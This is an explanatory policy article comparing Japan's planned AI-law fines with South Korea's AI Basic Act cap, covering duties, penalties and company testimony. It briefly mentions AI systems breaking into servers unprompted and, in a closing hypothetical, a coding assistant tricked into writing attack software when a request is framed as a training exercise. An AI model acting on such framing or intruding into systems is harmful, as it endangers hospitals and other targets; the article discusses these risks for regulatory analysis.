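# How large the fines in Japan's AI law should be, compared with South Korea's cap

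## Japan's AI law and the plan to add penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act is the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Japanese Law Translation (2025), the government's collection of statutes in English, gives its full title as the "Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology". The Act deals with research, shared facilities, training and Japan's part in writing international rules, and it contains no penalties.

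The government now plans to add penalties to the law. Under an amendment outlined on 27 November 2026, the state could fine a company that offers powerful AI services in Japan and disobeys an official order about their safety. The maximum fine would be 100 million yen, or about $628,000, according to Faisal (2026) in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology news site Paktechstan. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and caps fines at 30 million won, or about $21,000. The Japanese maximum would be roughly thirty times the Korean one.

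The two maximum fines are natural to compare because the countries are neighbours and their AI laws came fully into force within five months of each other, but the ratio alone is not enough to decide how large Japan's should be. Both might be too low to change what a large company does, and a maximum that suits one set of duties may be wrong for another.

### What the Act lets the state do

Most of the Act is about the government. It sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires the government to adopt a national AI basic plan. One Asia Lawyers Group found in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter for companies, that in substance only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, is directed at businesses. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI in their work are to cooperate with national and local government policies.

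Article 16 sets out the state's powers over companies, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Officials gather information on trends in AI development and use. They also analyse cases in which someone has developed or used AI for an improper purpose or by inappropriate methods and infringed citizens' rights and interests. Based on what they find, they can give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures".

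Suppose a chatbot gives out people's private details. Officials can ask the company that runs it for an explanation, study what went wrong and advise a change. If the company does not reply or ignores the advice, it faces no fine under the AI Promotion Act. It may still be liable under another law, such as a privacy law, depending on what that law covers.

The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted guidelines under Article 13 of the Act in December 2025, and the government published a new version of its separate guidelines for AI businesses in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group warned companies not to treat the lack of binding rules as permission to do nothing, because these documents set the standard of conduct in practice. However, a company that departs from the guidelines faces no fine for doing so.

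### Why the Act has no penalties

The omission was deliberate. In February 2025 two linked advisory panels, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 (the government's AI strategy council and its study group on AI rules), delivered the interim report on which the Act builds. The study group had met seven times since July 2024 and heard from fifteen researchers, businesses and others. The panels noted complaints that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, as well as public unease about the technology. They recommended a mixture of laws and guidelines that relied heavily on existing statutes. Articles 7 and 16 closely follow the panels' design, in which the state would investigate and advise, and companies would cooperate.

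The Cabinet Office gave the same reasons after the Act had passed. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*, a briefing from November 2025, it described the Act as an addition to the criminal code and to the laws for particular industries, and stated the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. On this view, Japan's main problem was too little AI, a fine would give hesitant companies another reason to hold back, and other laws could already punish serious harm done with AI.

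In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, White & Case lawyers 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues (2026) described the Act as consistent with the voluntary guidelines Japan had relied on before. They contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which has wide-ranging duties and large fines.

A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic conditions, and to take "necessary measures" if the review shows a need for them. This provision is the basis for the current reform.

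### Why it came to look too weak

The most concrete evidence is a report that some businesses had not cooperated with a state inquiry under Article 16 of the Act. The working group, a Cabinet Office panel of seven experts reviewing the law, wrote this in a draft outline of 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the outline identifies neither the businesses nor the inquiry.

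That is weak evidence for choosing a figure. It shows that voluntary cooperation can fail, but not how often. The reason a company doesn't cooperate also matters a great deal when setting a fine. A company that kept silent to protect trade secrets might answer if the fine exceeded what it would lose by disclosing them, while one with no staff or assets in Japan might ignore the request however large the maximum fine was.

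Members of the working group had already raised doubts about Article 16 at their first meeting, on 28 October. The published summary, which does not name speakers, includes remarks that voluntary information-gathering works in some areas but fails in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Because Article 16 applies after someone's rights have been harmed, members also asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. They also pointed out, as 日本時事新聞 reports, that the laws for particular industries apply close to the point of use. A bank or hospital that uses AI has its own regulator, but the company that trains and tests the model may have none at that stage.

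This last point weakens the original case for doing without penalties. In 2025 the drafters could rely on existing law as long as they expected familiar harms, in which an identifiable user had broken an identifiable rule. By autumn 2026 officials were worried about other harms. The document setting up the working group refers to fears that people will misuse high-performance AI, or that such AI will behave unexpectedly, and that lives will be in serious danger as a result. The working group's draft outline adds that concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and unexpected AI behaviour had grown since the start of 2026.

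Press accounts of the government's aims mention both worries, over uncooperative companies and over dangerous models. IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Japan's Kyodo News, wrote in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026) that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to enter talks. A fine meant to get a report out of a reluctant company has to exceed what the company would lose by handing it over. A fine meant to make a company delay or rebuild a profitable product would have to be larger, because the company has far more to lose by obeying.

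### The review, from summer 2026 to the planned bill

The first formal step came on 14 July 2026, when the cabinet adopted a revised AI basic plan that commits the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules actively and constantly. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), a submission dated 23 June, the Japan Association of New Economy, an industry group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft. It asked for about a month.

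Penalties entered the public discussion in October. A new council of ministers and experts on AI and digital reform first met on 22 October. 정 (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, reported in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* that the government was considering criminal or administrative fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or ignored inquiries and corrective orders (binding instructions to fix a failing). While planning these penalties for a few dangerous cases, the government also wanted to get more AI into use, and the same council was to loosen the rules that keep AI out of work reserved for lawyers and tax accountants.

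The working group met for the first time six days later. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other members are two academics, two practising lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them it was no longer enough to debate only whether to tighten or loosen regulation. Several members urged restraint. They did not want an AI law to cover every risk involving AI, and they warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. Others asked the group to consider emergency orders and, for the most serious dangers to the public, direct penalties.

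Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi publicly committed to the review on 9 November, at an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government. Two days later, at the working group's second meeting, the secretariat presented a first sketch of the amendment. The amendment would apply only to AI systems above a certain level of capability, and only to a specified group of risks from them. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover everything else. Companies covered by the amendment would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could issue recommendations (formal requests to correct something) and, if necessary, orders with a penalty for disobedience.

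Six companies gave evidence that day: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. They disagreed on how much law was needed. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for the makers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose requirements that companies must meet before releasing a product.

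The papers for the second meeting also included a table of Western penalties, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, and California and other American states have civil penalties of up to $1 million. The table left out South Korea because it compared only Europe and America. Beside the table's figures, 100 million yen looks modest, at a little under two thirds of the American maximum and a small fraction of the European one.

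On 18 November the working group circulated its draft outline instead of meeting in person a third time. Members wrote that the 2025 promotion policy did not need to change and that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate. They favoured "indirect" penalties, which fall on a company only when it defies the state, and they wanted the rules to fit with those of other countries so that global companies would not face needless extra work. The outline did not specify a type of fine, a maximum amount or a date for the bill.

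The government's AI strategy panel, which includes the working group, outlined the draft bill on Friday 27 November, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press carried by Tuoi Tre News. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and operators to report serious incidents. It would also let the government punish businesses that disobey its orders. Jiji interpreted the bill as drafted with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

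According to a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), the safety measures would require companies to ensure that their AI systems refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Companies would also have to prevent their systems from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. The duties would apply to providers with a certain number of users in Japan, and the penalties would not apply to people who only use AI.

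Neither of these reports gives an amount. The figure of 100 million yen comes from Faisal's article of 29 November, which also lists prison terms of up to a year for individuals, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that do not comply.

Meanwhile, the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to remove obstacles to the use of AI, as Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*. The penalties will go to the Diet separately, in an amendment the government aims to submit during the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in mid-January. The maximum fine could still change before the amendment is submitted.

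## What South Korea's 30 million won cap covers

Article 43 of South Korea's AI Basic Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won. These are non-criminal fines that officials impose for breaking a regulatory duty. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, can fine a company immediately for breaking either of two duties. For most of the others, it must first issue an order, and can fine the company only if the company disobeys.

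The table shows what can happen to a company that breaks each duty. It draws on *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, and *The Basic AI Act*, a Venture Square article for start-ups.

| Duty | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | A fine of up to 30 million won |
| Appoint a domestic agent, for some companies based abroad (Article 36) | A fine of up to 30 million won |
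| Obey a suspension or corrective order (Article 40) | A fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label the output of generative AI (Article 31) | A corrective order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Check whether a system is high-impact AI and, if so, manage its risks (Articles 33 and 34) | A corrective order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models and report the results (Article 32) | A corrective order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
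| Assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights (Article 35) | Nothing, because the assessment is voluntary |

The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (English translation by CSET, 2025) defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. It lists ten such fields, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans, and lets the government add more by decree.

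Cooley, an American law firm, also lists refusing a government inspection as a breach that can bring a fine. Shin & Kim do not mention it, so it is safer to count three breaches. If refusal brings no fine, a company can keep investigators out without risking a penalty until the ministry gives it an order. Uncooperative companies are one of the problems Japan wants its own penalties to solve.

Many steps can separate a breach of the duty on the largest models from a fine. The duty has three conditions: training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the model uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could affect people's basic rights widely and seriously. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that a model must meet all three. The developer then has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to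 the ministry.

If a developer trains such a model and sends nothing, the ministry can fine it only after investigating, ordering it to comply, and finding that it disobeyed. But the ministry could immediately fine a small firm that sold a translation app running on generative AI without telling its users in advance. Japan's planned fine, like the developer's, is for disobeying an order, so its closest Korean equivalent is the fine under Article 40.

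Even the duty to tell users has exceptions. A company need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious, or if it uses the AI only for its own internal work. At a Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026, reported in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself could argue that it provides customers with loans and not with AI. On that reading, the bank would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, although the decision affects them. Kang did not say that this reading was correct, and asked for the law to be clarified so that companies could not adopt it.

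### How large an actual fine would be

Article 43 sets only the maximum fine. Kim, Kang and Na (2017) explain in *A Legislative Model for a Rational Administrative Fine System* that a general statute governs how Korean officials impose and collect administrative fines. They describe such a fine as a way to indirectly compel people to carry out public duties, distinct from criminal punishment and from a surcharge.

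The enforcement decree of a Korean law normally contains a table of fines for each breach, often with higher amounts for a second or third offence within a set period. The guides by Shin & Kim and Cooley give only the 30 million won ceiling for the AI Basic Act, and a first offender would not necessarily pay that much.

Repeated fines would add up slowly. Neither guide mentions a daily fine for a company that keeps disobeying. If the ministry could issue ten separate orders and impose the maximum fine each time the company defied one, the total would be 300 million won (about $210,000), a third of the maximum reported for a single Japanese fine.

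A company based abroad that is fined for disobeying an order may then have to appoint a domestic agent, even if it would otherwise be too small to need one. It can also be fined for failing to appoint one.

### Which foreign companies need a domestic agent

A domestic agent is a representative that a foreign company appoints in Korea to answer its regulator. The duty applies to companies that have no address or office in the country and meet at least one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives them as follows:

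- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The agent represents the company in three tasks: submitting safety results for the largest models, asking the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact AI, and carrying out the safety measures for high-impact AI.

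Shin & Kim's *‘국내대리인’ 지정제도 시행(2019. 3. 19.)* (2019) lists the same three figures for an earlier duty on foreign online services to appoint a domestic agent, which began in March 2019 under the law on information networks. That law also required an agent from any foreign service that the regulator had asked for documents. The equivalent condition in the AI Basic Act applies much later, once a company has already been fined for defying an order.

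In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest technology companies. Min was commenting on the September 2025 draft decree, which had the same figures. The criticism fits the 1 trillion won threshold better than the other two. A company has to meet only one threshold, and a foreign firm with $7 million a year in AI revenue is not one of the largest. A $21,000 fine is at least noticeable for such a firm, but it is 0.003% of annual sales for a company with 1 trillion won in revenue.

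### The grace period

The ministry has put off using even these small fines. When the Act came into force, the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, which Shin & Kim report covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. Without corrective orders, no company can be fined for disobeying one. The ministry has therefore in effect suspended enforcement of the duties on high-impact AI and the largest models, as well as the duty to tell users, although companies are still legally bound by all of them.

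There are exceptions for serious cases. The ministry said in January that it would investigate only when there had been deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today. According to the International Trade Administration's guide, the exceptions also apply to fines. Most companies that break the rules during this period can expect advice instead, and the ministry runs a help desk for questions about the Act.

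The length of the grace period was a compromise. In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, told parliament that the government's power to investigate start-ups put heavy pressure on them, and that the government was considering suspending that power. Asia Business Daily reported that the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga wanted start-ups to have three years free of investigations and fines. The following month the Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft decree with a grace period of at least one year for fines.

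The grace period ends in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, asked the government to extend it. ETNews's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026) reports that the federation wants more time because it is still unclear how companies should meet the transparency duties and the ministry has not finished its detailed rules on high-impact AI. One AI developer told the federation that a company might build its systems around provisional standards and then have to rebuild them. The government had not announced a decision.

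ETNews also cites a survey of 101 start-ups, presented in parliament in January, in which only 2% said they had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out. The survey dates from around the time the Act came into force, so it does not show how many were ready by December, but it helps explain why the government was reluctant to begin with fines.

ETNews mentions no fines imposed under the Act so far, and there has been little opportunity for any because investigations are suspended in all but the most serious cases. Companies have not yet faced a real prospect of paying 30 million won, so South Korea's experience can't show whether that amount is enough to make them comply.

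### What changed in 2026

Parliament amended the Act on 30 December 2025 but left the fines unchanged. Parts of the amendment took effect with the rest of the Act in January 2026. The remainder took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

These changes promote AI by encouraging public bodies to buy AI products, helping people who have trouble getting access to AI, and supporting research institutes and start-ups. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), which covers the accompanying changes to the decree, lists no change to the fines.

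A new government policy makes a higher cap for ordinary breaches unlikely in the near future. On 6 November, the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for future AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ministries are to amend existing laws before proposing new ones and to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding to them. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in bills mentioning AI. Members of parliament and the government had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's full four years.

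Under the principles, the government intends to legislate tougher rules quickly if misuse of AI creates a real risk to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing law can't deal with. The Japanese government gives similar reasons for its own amendment.

### Why the cap is low

The low cap and the grace period both fit what the South Korean ministry calls "minimum regulation". Digital Today reported fears that the Act would hold back the country's AI industry, and described the grace period as a way to soften the shock and let companies adapt.

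The cap also fits the range of companies that the Act covers. The same maximum applies to a start-up that forgets to put a notice on its website and to a multinational that defies an order about a dangerous system. A cap set as a fixed sum of money has to be tolerable for the smallest company that might pay it, unless officials can be trusted to keep small companies' fines far below the maximum. Japan has less need for this caution because its penalties are to apply only to providers of powerful AI with a certain number of users.

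Some large companies have praised the Korean approach. 심 (2026) reported in October, in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, saw the Act as a useful example for regulators elsewhere. The article praises South Korea for spending the first year on guidance and on getting the system running before turning to punishment. AWS sells AI services and benefits from light enforcement, so its approval is not strong evidence that the approach protects the public.

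### The criticism that the law has little force

Min calls 30 million won a "nominal sum" and argues that the government weakened the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The draft decree added no new fields to the list of high-impact AI. It also set the computing threshold for the largest models at ten times the European one, so very few would qualify. In Min's view, effective oversight of AI in South Korea will have to come from data protection law.

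Min described the grace period as "multi-year" before the government had settled its length. The ministry then committed to at least one year, which partly answers the complaint about delay. If it grants the extension that employers want, Min's description will be right.

Besides fining a company, the ministry can order it to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley. For a company with millions of paying users, a week's suspension could easily cost more than 30 million won. Most large companies would also not want to damage their reputation by being seen to defy a government.

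This works only for companies that would obey anyway. The penalty under the Act for ignoring a suspension order is the same 30 million won, so the more valuable the service, the more a company gains by keeping it running. Min's criticism is persuasive here, and it applies directly to Japan, where the penalty is to depend entirely on orders.

### The criticism that the duties are too broad

Other critics think the Act already asks too much of companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, objects to the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and says these could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. CCIA (2025), a trade group for technology companies, complains that the term for a covered AI business is too broad and that the ministry uses it inconsistently. It wants a clear division between the duties of companies that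 develop AI systems and those of companies that use them in their own services.

Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University who heads the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example. Kang said at the November seminar that companies cannot easily tell whether the category includes setting insurance premiums, automated investing, or personnel decisions other than hiring. It is also unclear how much influence an AI score must have for the system to count as high-impact when an employee makes the final decision.

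The government can reply that a low cap and a grace period limit the cost of an honest mistake. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact AI is not fined for that mistake alone. It first receives a corrective order and a chance to fix the problem. Companies that are unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling in advance.

That reply deals with the fines but not with the cost of working out what the law requires, which a start-up without a legal department has to pay whatever the cap is. Clearer definitions would help more than a smaller fine. The Act can be too broad in some places and too narrow in others, and clearer definitions would also close gaps like the one Kang found in the loan example, where vague wording might leave out people the law should protect.

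The vagueness of a general duty is a good reason to keep the fine for breaching it low. It is a weaker reason when a company has refused to follow a specific order, because the company then knows what the ministry wants. South Korea applies the same cap to both situations. Japan could accept the Korean argument for low fines when a company breaches a general duty and still set a much higher maximum for refusing an order.

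### South Korea's larger fines for data protection

South Korea has imposed much larger penalties on technology companies in other areas. In 2022 its data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered two online platforms to pay a total of about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million at the exchange rate used for the AI Basic Act's cap). The platforms had failed to get valid consent before using people's personal information for targeted advertising, according to *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Chung, Han et al., 2025). The total is more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

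The data protection regulator imposed a surcharge, a non-criminal payment that a regulator usually calculates from a company's sales. A surcharge can therefore grow with the size of the business, while the AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won for companies of any size.

Small administrative fines are common in South Korea as well. Chung and colleagues also describe a 2023 case in which the Korea Communications Commission fined five providers of child-monitoring apps a total of 16.5 million won for tracking the locations of children under 14 without the consent the law required. The fines averaged 3.3 million won each, for what many parents would consider a serious failing. The cap in the AI Basic Act is therefore normal for a Korean administrative fine, and the unusual decision was to leave a surcharge out of a law about such powerful technology.

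Korean lawmakers are also considering tougher sanctions in related fields. The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) reported a bill in October that would punish companies for obstructing investigations into data breaches. At the end of November, The Korea Herald's *Korea eyes tougher telecom fines, reforms IPO rules* (2026) reported another that would increase fines in telecommunications. Both are still proposals, but the October bill deals with the same lack of cooperation that Japan's working group reported.

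## Deciding what is punished: the breach itself or defiance of an order

Japan has to decide what its fine will punish before it can settle the amount. A direct penalty punishes a company for breaking a duty, for example by offering a powerful AI system without the safeguards the law requires. An indirect penalty punishes a company only for ignoring a government order or refusing a government demand for a report. South Korea's AI Basic Act has both, while Japan's working group chose indirect penalties.

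### The options

The government could have kept the AI Promotion Act as it is and relied on guidance. It still intends to do this for most AI, because the amendment would cover only certain risks from high-performance systems. A simple hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly and a powerful chatbot that gives bad tax advice would both stay under existing statutes and guidelines.

Members had also raised direct penalties and emergency orders at their first meeting. A direct penalty would let the state punish a company without warning it first, as soon as the state had shown that the company lacked the required safeguards.

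Emergency orders would save time. Normally officials would ask a company to correct a problem and issue an order only if the company did nothing. If an AI system were helping someone attack a power grid, officials could skip the request and order the company to act at once. The company would still pay a fine only if it disobeyed the order, so the state could use emergency orders without penalizing the breach itself.

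By 18 November the working group had settled on indirect penalties. 日本時事新聞 lists the five subjects that the group's draft outline would put into law: a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The list does not include emergency orders, but the bill's drafters could still include them in the general power to issue orders.

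### Why the working group chose indirect penalties

The working group wrote that the state should punish companies that do not respond when officials ask for a report or tell them to take a measure, but should not directly punish acts or omissions in the development or use of AI. Members were mainly concerned with access to information. If serious harm has happened or is likely, they considered it "indispensable" for the government to get the information it needs from companies quickly and work out a response.

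This reasoning fits the one recorded failure under the present Act, in which some businesses did not cooperate with an inquiry. It fits the fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons less well, because information that officials collect after an attack can't undo it.

The working group also wanted to protect AI development. If companies could be punished for any inadequate safeguard, they might delay products or keep them out of Japan because they could not be sure which safeguards officials would accept. Members asked for predictable duties and clear criteria. An order is clear because it tells a specific company what it must do.

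Other concerns in the draft outline give the choice less support. Members wanted companies to avoid filing the same report under several laws, and wanted officials to take care with trade secrets about how companies build high-performance models. Both are good reasons to keep reporting light, but a penalty for refusing to report puts pressure on a company to hand over the information it most wants to keep secret.

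The wish to fit in with other countries' rules is, if anything, a reason to punish the breach itself. In the comparison table that the working group received, the European and Californian fines are for breaking the law. Copying the duties in those laws would spare global companies extra work even if Japan punished only defiance of an order, but its penalties would then work differently from those abroad.

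### From the safety duty to the penalty

Put together, the accounts of the plan describe the following procedure.

| Step | What happens | What a company risks by failing to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | The provider takes measures against cyberattacks and other serious harm | No fine for the failure itself |
| Incident report | The provider tells the government about a serious incident | Unclear, possibly a penalty |
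| Demand for information | Officials require the provider to report to them | A penalty for refusing and, reportedly, for a false report |
| Inspection | Officials visit the company | Unclear |
| Recommendation | The government asks the provider to improve its measures | No fine but, reportedly, public naming |
| Corrective order | The government instructs the provider to improve its measures | A penalty and, reportedly, public naming |
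| Penalty | The state punishes the provider for disobeying | A fine, with a reported maximum of 100 million yen |

The Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News and Kyodo's account, relayed by IT之家, both confirm every step except the demand for information and the inspection, so those two are less well established. According to Kyodo, officials issue an order only if a company ignores their recommendation, and turn to penalties only if it still refuses.

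The demand for information comes from the working group's draft outline of 18 November. The secretariat's sketch a week earlier mentioned only "reports" from companies. The draft outline divided these into reports a company makes when serious harm occurs and reports the state demands.

Only Faisal mentions inspections, public naming and the penalty for false reports, so these are less certain than the rest until the government publishes the bill. None of the three is surprising in a law of this kind.

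In Faisal's account, officials could inspect a company if they found its safeguards lacking. The AI Safety Institute would carry out technical assessments and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. These assessments are important in a system of indirect penalties because officials need a basis for a recommendation before they can move towards an order.

A company could be publicly named for ignoring either a recommendation or an order, so naming may be the first consequence it faces for ignoring the government, before any fine. The penalty for false reports would apply earlier, when a company reports an incident or responds to a demand for information. Without this penalty, a company could satisfy a demand with a reassuring but false answer.

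The draft outline doesn't settle whether a company could be punished just for ignoring a recommendation, because the working group described the penalties in two ways. In its explanation, they apply to companies that ignore a recommendation or a demand for a report, but in its list of subjects for the law, they apply to breaches of "the reporting duty or orders". Kyodo's later account makes it fairly clear that ignoring a recommendation would not be enough, and the government would have to issue an order first.

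The reporting duty is harder to interpret. If the penalty covers the whole duty, the state could punish a company for failing to report a serious incident that officials had not yet heard of. This would be a direct penalty, because nobody would have asked the company for anything first, yet the working group described its approach as indirect. Jiji mentions punishment only for disobeying orders. The bill will have to settle whether failing to report is punishable without an order.

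### Who would have to comply

The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service, if the AI is powerful enough and people in Japan use it enough. For the performance threshold, the working group had in mind systems whose abilities could play a central part in causing serious harm. It would consider exempting services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose. A system that only reads X-rays would probably be exempt however well it performed.

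There are two reasons to base the law's coverage on how widely a service is used in Japan. A Japanese law should deal with services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and this test makes it easier for a company to recognise that it has legal duties there. The working group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" be covered once they reach a certain level of use.

According to Faisal, the government would designate companies as "specified service providers" based on their users and the performance of their products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek could all qualify. Designation would address members' worry about companies that cannot tell whether the rules apply to them, since a company on an official list would know that they do.

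The amendment would not penalize people and businesses that only use AI. According to the 日本時事新聞 report on the 11 November meeting, this is because criminal law and industry-specific laws already cover much of what users do wrong but leave gaps for providers. Using a chatbot to break into a bank, for example, is already a crime.

Companies that build a product on another company's model would probably be exempt from the main duties too. The working group thought it reasonable for the company that supplies the AI to take the safety measures, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on everyone further down the supply chain. For example, a travel agency that adds a booking assistant running on a large American model would not have to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon.

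This exemption makes sense only if someone further up the supply chain has the duty. The working group was thinking of companies that use AI whose safety the law has already secured. But a business might instead take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from a developer that offers no service in Japan, and it would then have no regulated supplier above it. On 28 October, members raised the related problem of open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify. If the bill exempts every company that builds on someone else's model, some of the least supervised systems could fall outside it.

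A law for service providers may also fail to cover models that a company has not yet released, unless the duties of a company with a service on the market extend to the models it is still developing. Members had already noticed this gap in the laws for particular industries. The secretariat said on 11 November that it would work out how to treat research, development and the provision of services. Kyodo's report on that meeting, relayed by IT之家, also described the division of work among AI companies as a question for further discussion.

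Both main thresholds remain unset. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and other American states use 10²⁶. The working group has not proposed a figure for Japan. A participant at its first meeting said that the amount of computing involved would fall over time, so the law would also need to classify models by measuring what they can do. That is a sound objection to a threshold based on computing alone, since a model that can find security flaws is just as dangerous if its training took less computing.

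The required number of users is also unknown, as is the line between a serious incident and a minor one. Kyodo reported after the 27 November outline that the government would decide the detailed criteria later. Until it does, a medium-sized Japanese developer cannot tell whether the penalties apply to it.

### What Anthropic and Google told the working group

The Cabinet Office asked the six companies at the 11 November hearing how they saw the risks of AI, what they were doing about them, and what combination of binding law and voluntary guidance they thought necessary. It did not ask how large a fine should be. The 日本時事新聞 account of the written submissions includes no view on that from Anthropic or Google. The Cabinet Office has not published the submissions of OpenAI and Sakana AI.

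Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules and said that reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months would be suitable legal requirements. It also asked for a system in which several countries would accept the same model evaluation and report, and suggested that reports to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process should count towards the Japanese duty.

Google was more cautious. Besides opposing duties that apply before a product's release, it asked Japan to align any incident reporting with existing rules on reporting cyber incidents, and to limit it to events such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its home country, or whether it released its models openly.

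Google's proposal on incidents conflicts with the position of the working group, whose members wrote that the government must be able to collect information when serious harm is likely, as well as after it has happened. Under Google's rule, a company that discovered its model had nearly helped someone shut down a power station would not have to report it, and officials would lose a warning that might have let them act in time.

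Google's objection to duties before release is also hard to reconcile fully with the plan. A model has to refuse dangerous questions from its first day on the market, so its provider must build and test the safeguards beforehand, even if the law requires no official approval. The objection makes more sense as an argument against requiring a licence or a review before each launch, but the accounts of the bill mention neither.

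The new duties could apply to both companies, and both have commercial reasons for their views. A report that several countries accept would save Anthropic money, and fewer incident reports would save Google work. Anthropic's support for binding rules still carries some weight, because those rules would expose it to penalties. That support does not extend to any particular fine, or to choosing a direct penalty over an indirect one.

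The working group's draft outline matches the companies' positions on several points, including trade secrets, overlapping reports and compatibility with foreign rules. But members had already called for restraint two weeks before the hearing, so the overlap does not show that the companies changed anyone's mind.

### A case: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company offers a coding assistant to several million people in Japan, and the law covers it. In April the company notices that the assistant will write working attack software if a user describes the target as a training exercise. It puts off fixing the problem, and in May criminals use the assistant to shut down a hospital's computers.

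By April the company has already broken its safety duty, because it has known about a serious weakness and done nothing. Under the planned law it cannot be fined for this, even after the attack on the hospital.

The company should now report the incident. Whether it faces a penalty for not doing so depends on how the bill treats reports that companies must make on their own initiative.

In June the police trace the attack to the assistant, and officials demand the company's records. If the bill follows the draft outline, this is the first point at which the company clearly risks a fine, because the state can punish a refusal. The company can avoid the fine by answering truthfully, so it hands over the records and pays nothing, even though they show that it knew about the weakness in April.

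Officials conclude in July that the safeguards are inadequate and recommend that the company fix them. The company does nothing. The government cannot fine it at this point, but might name it publicly if Faisal's account is right. In August the government issues a corrective order with an end-of-month deadline.

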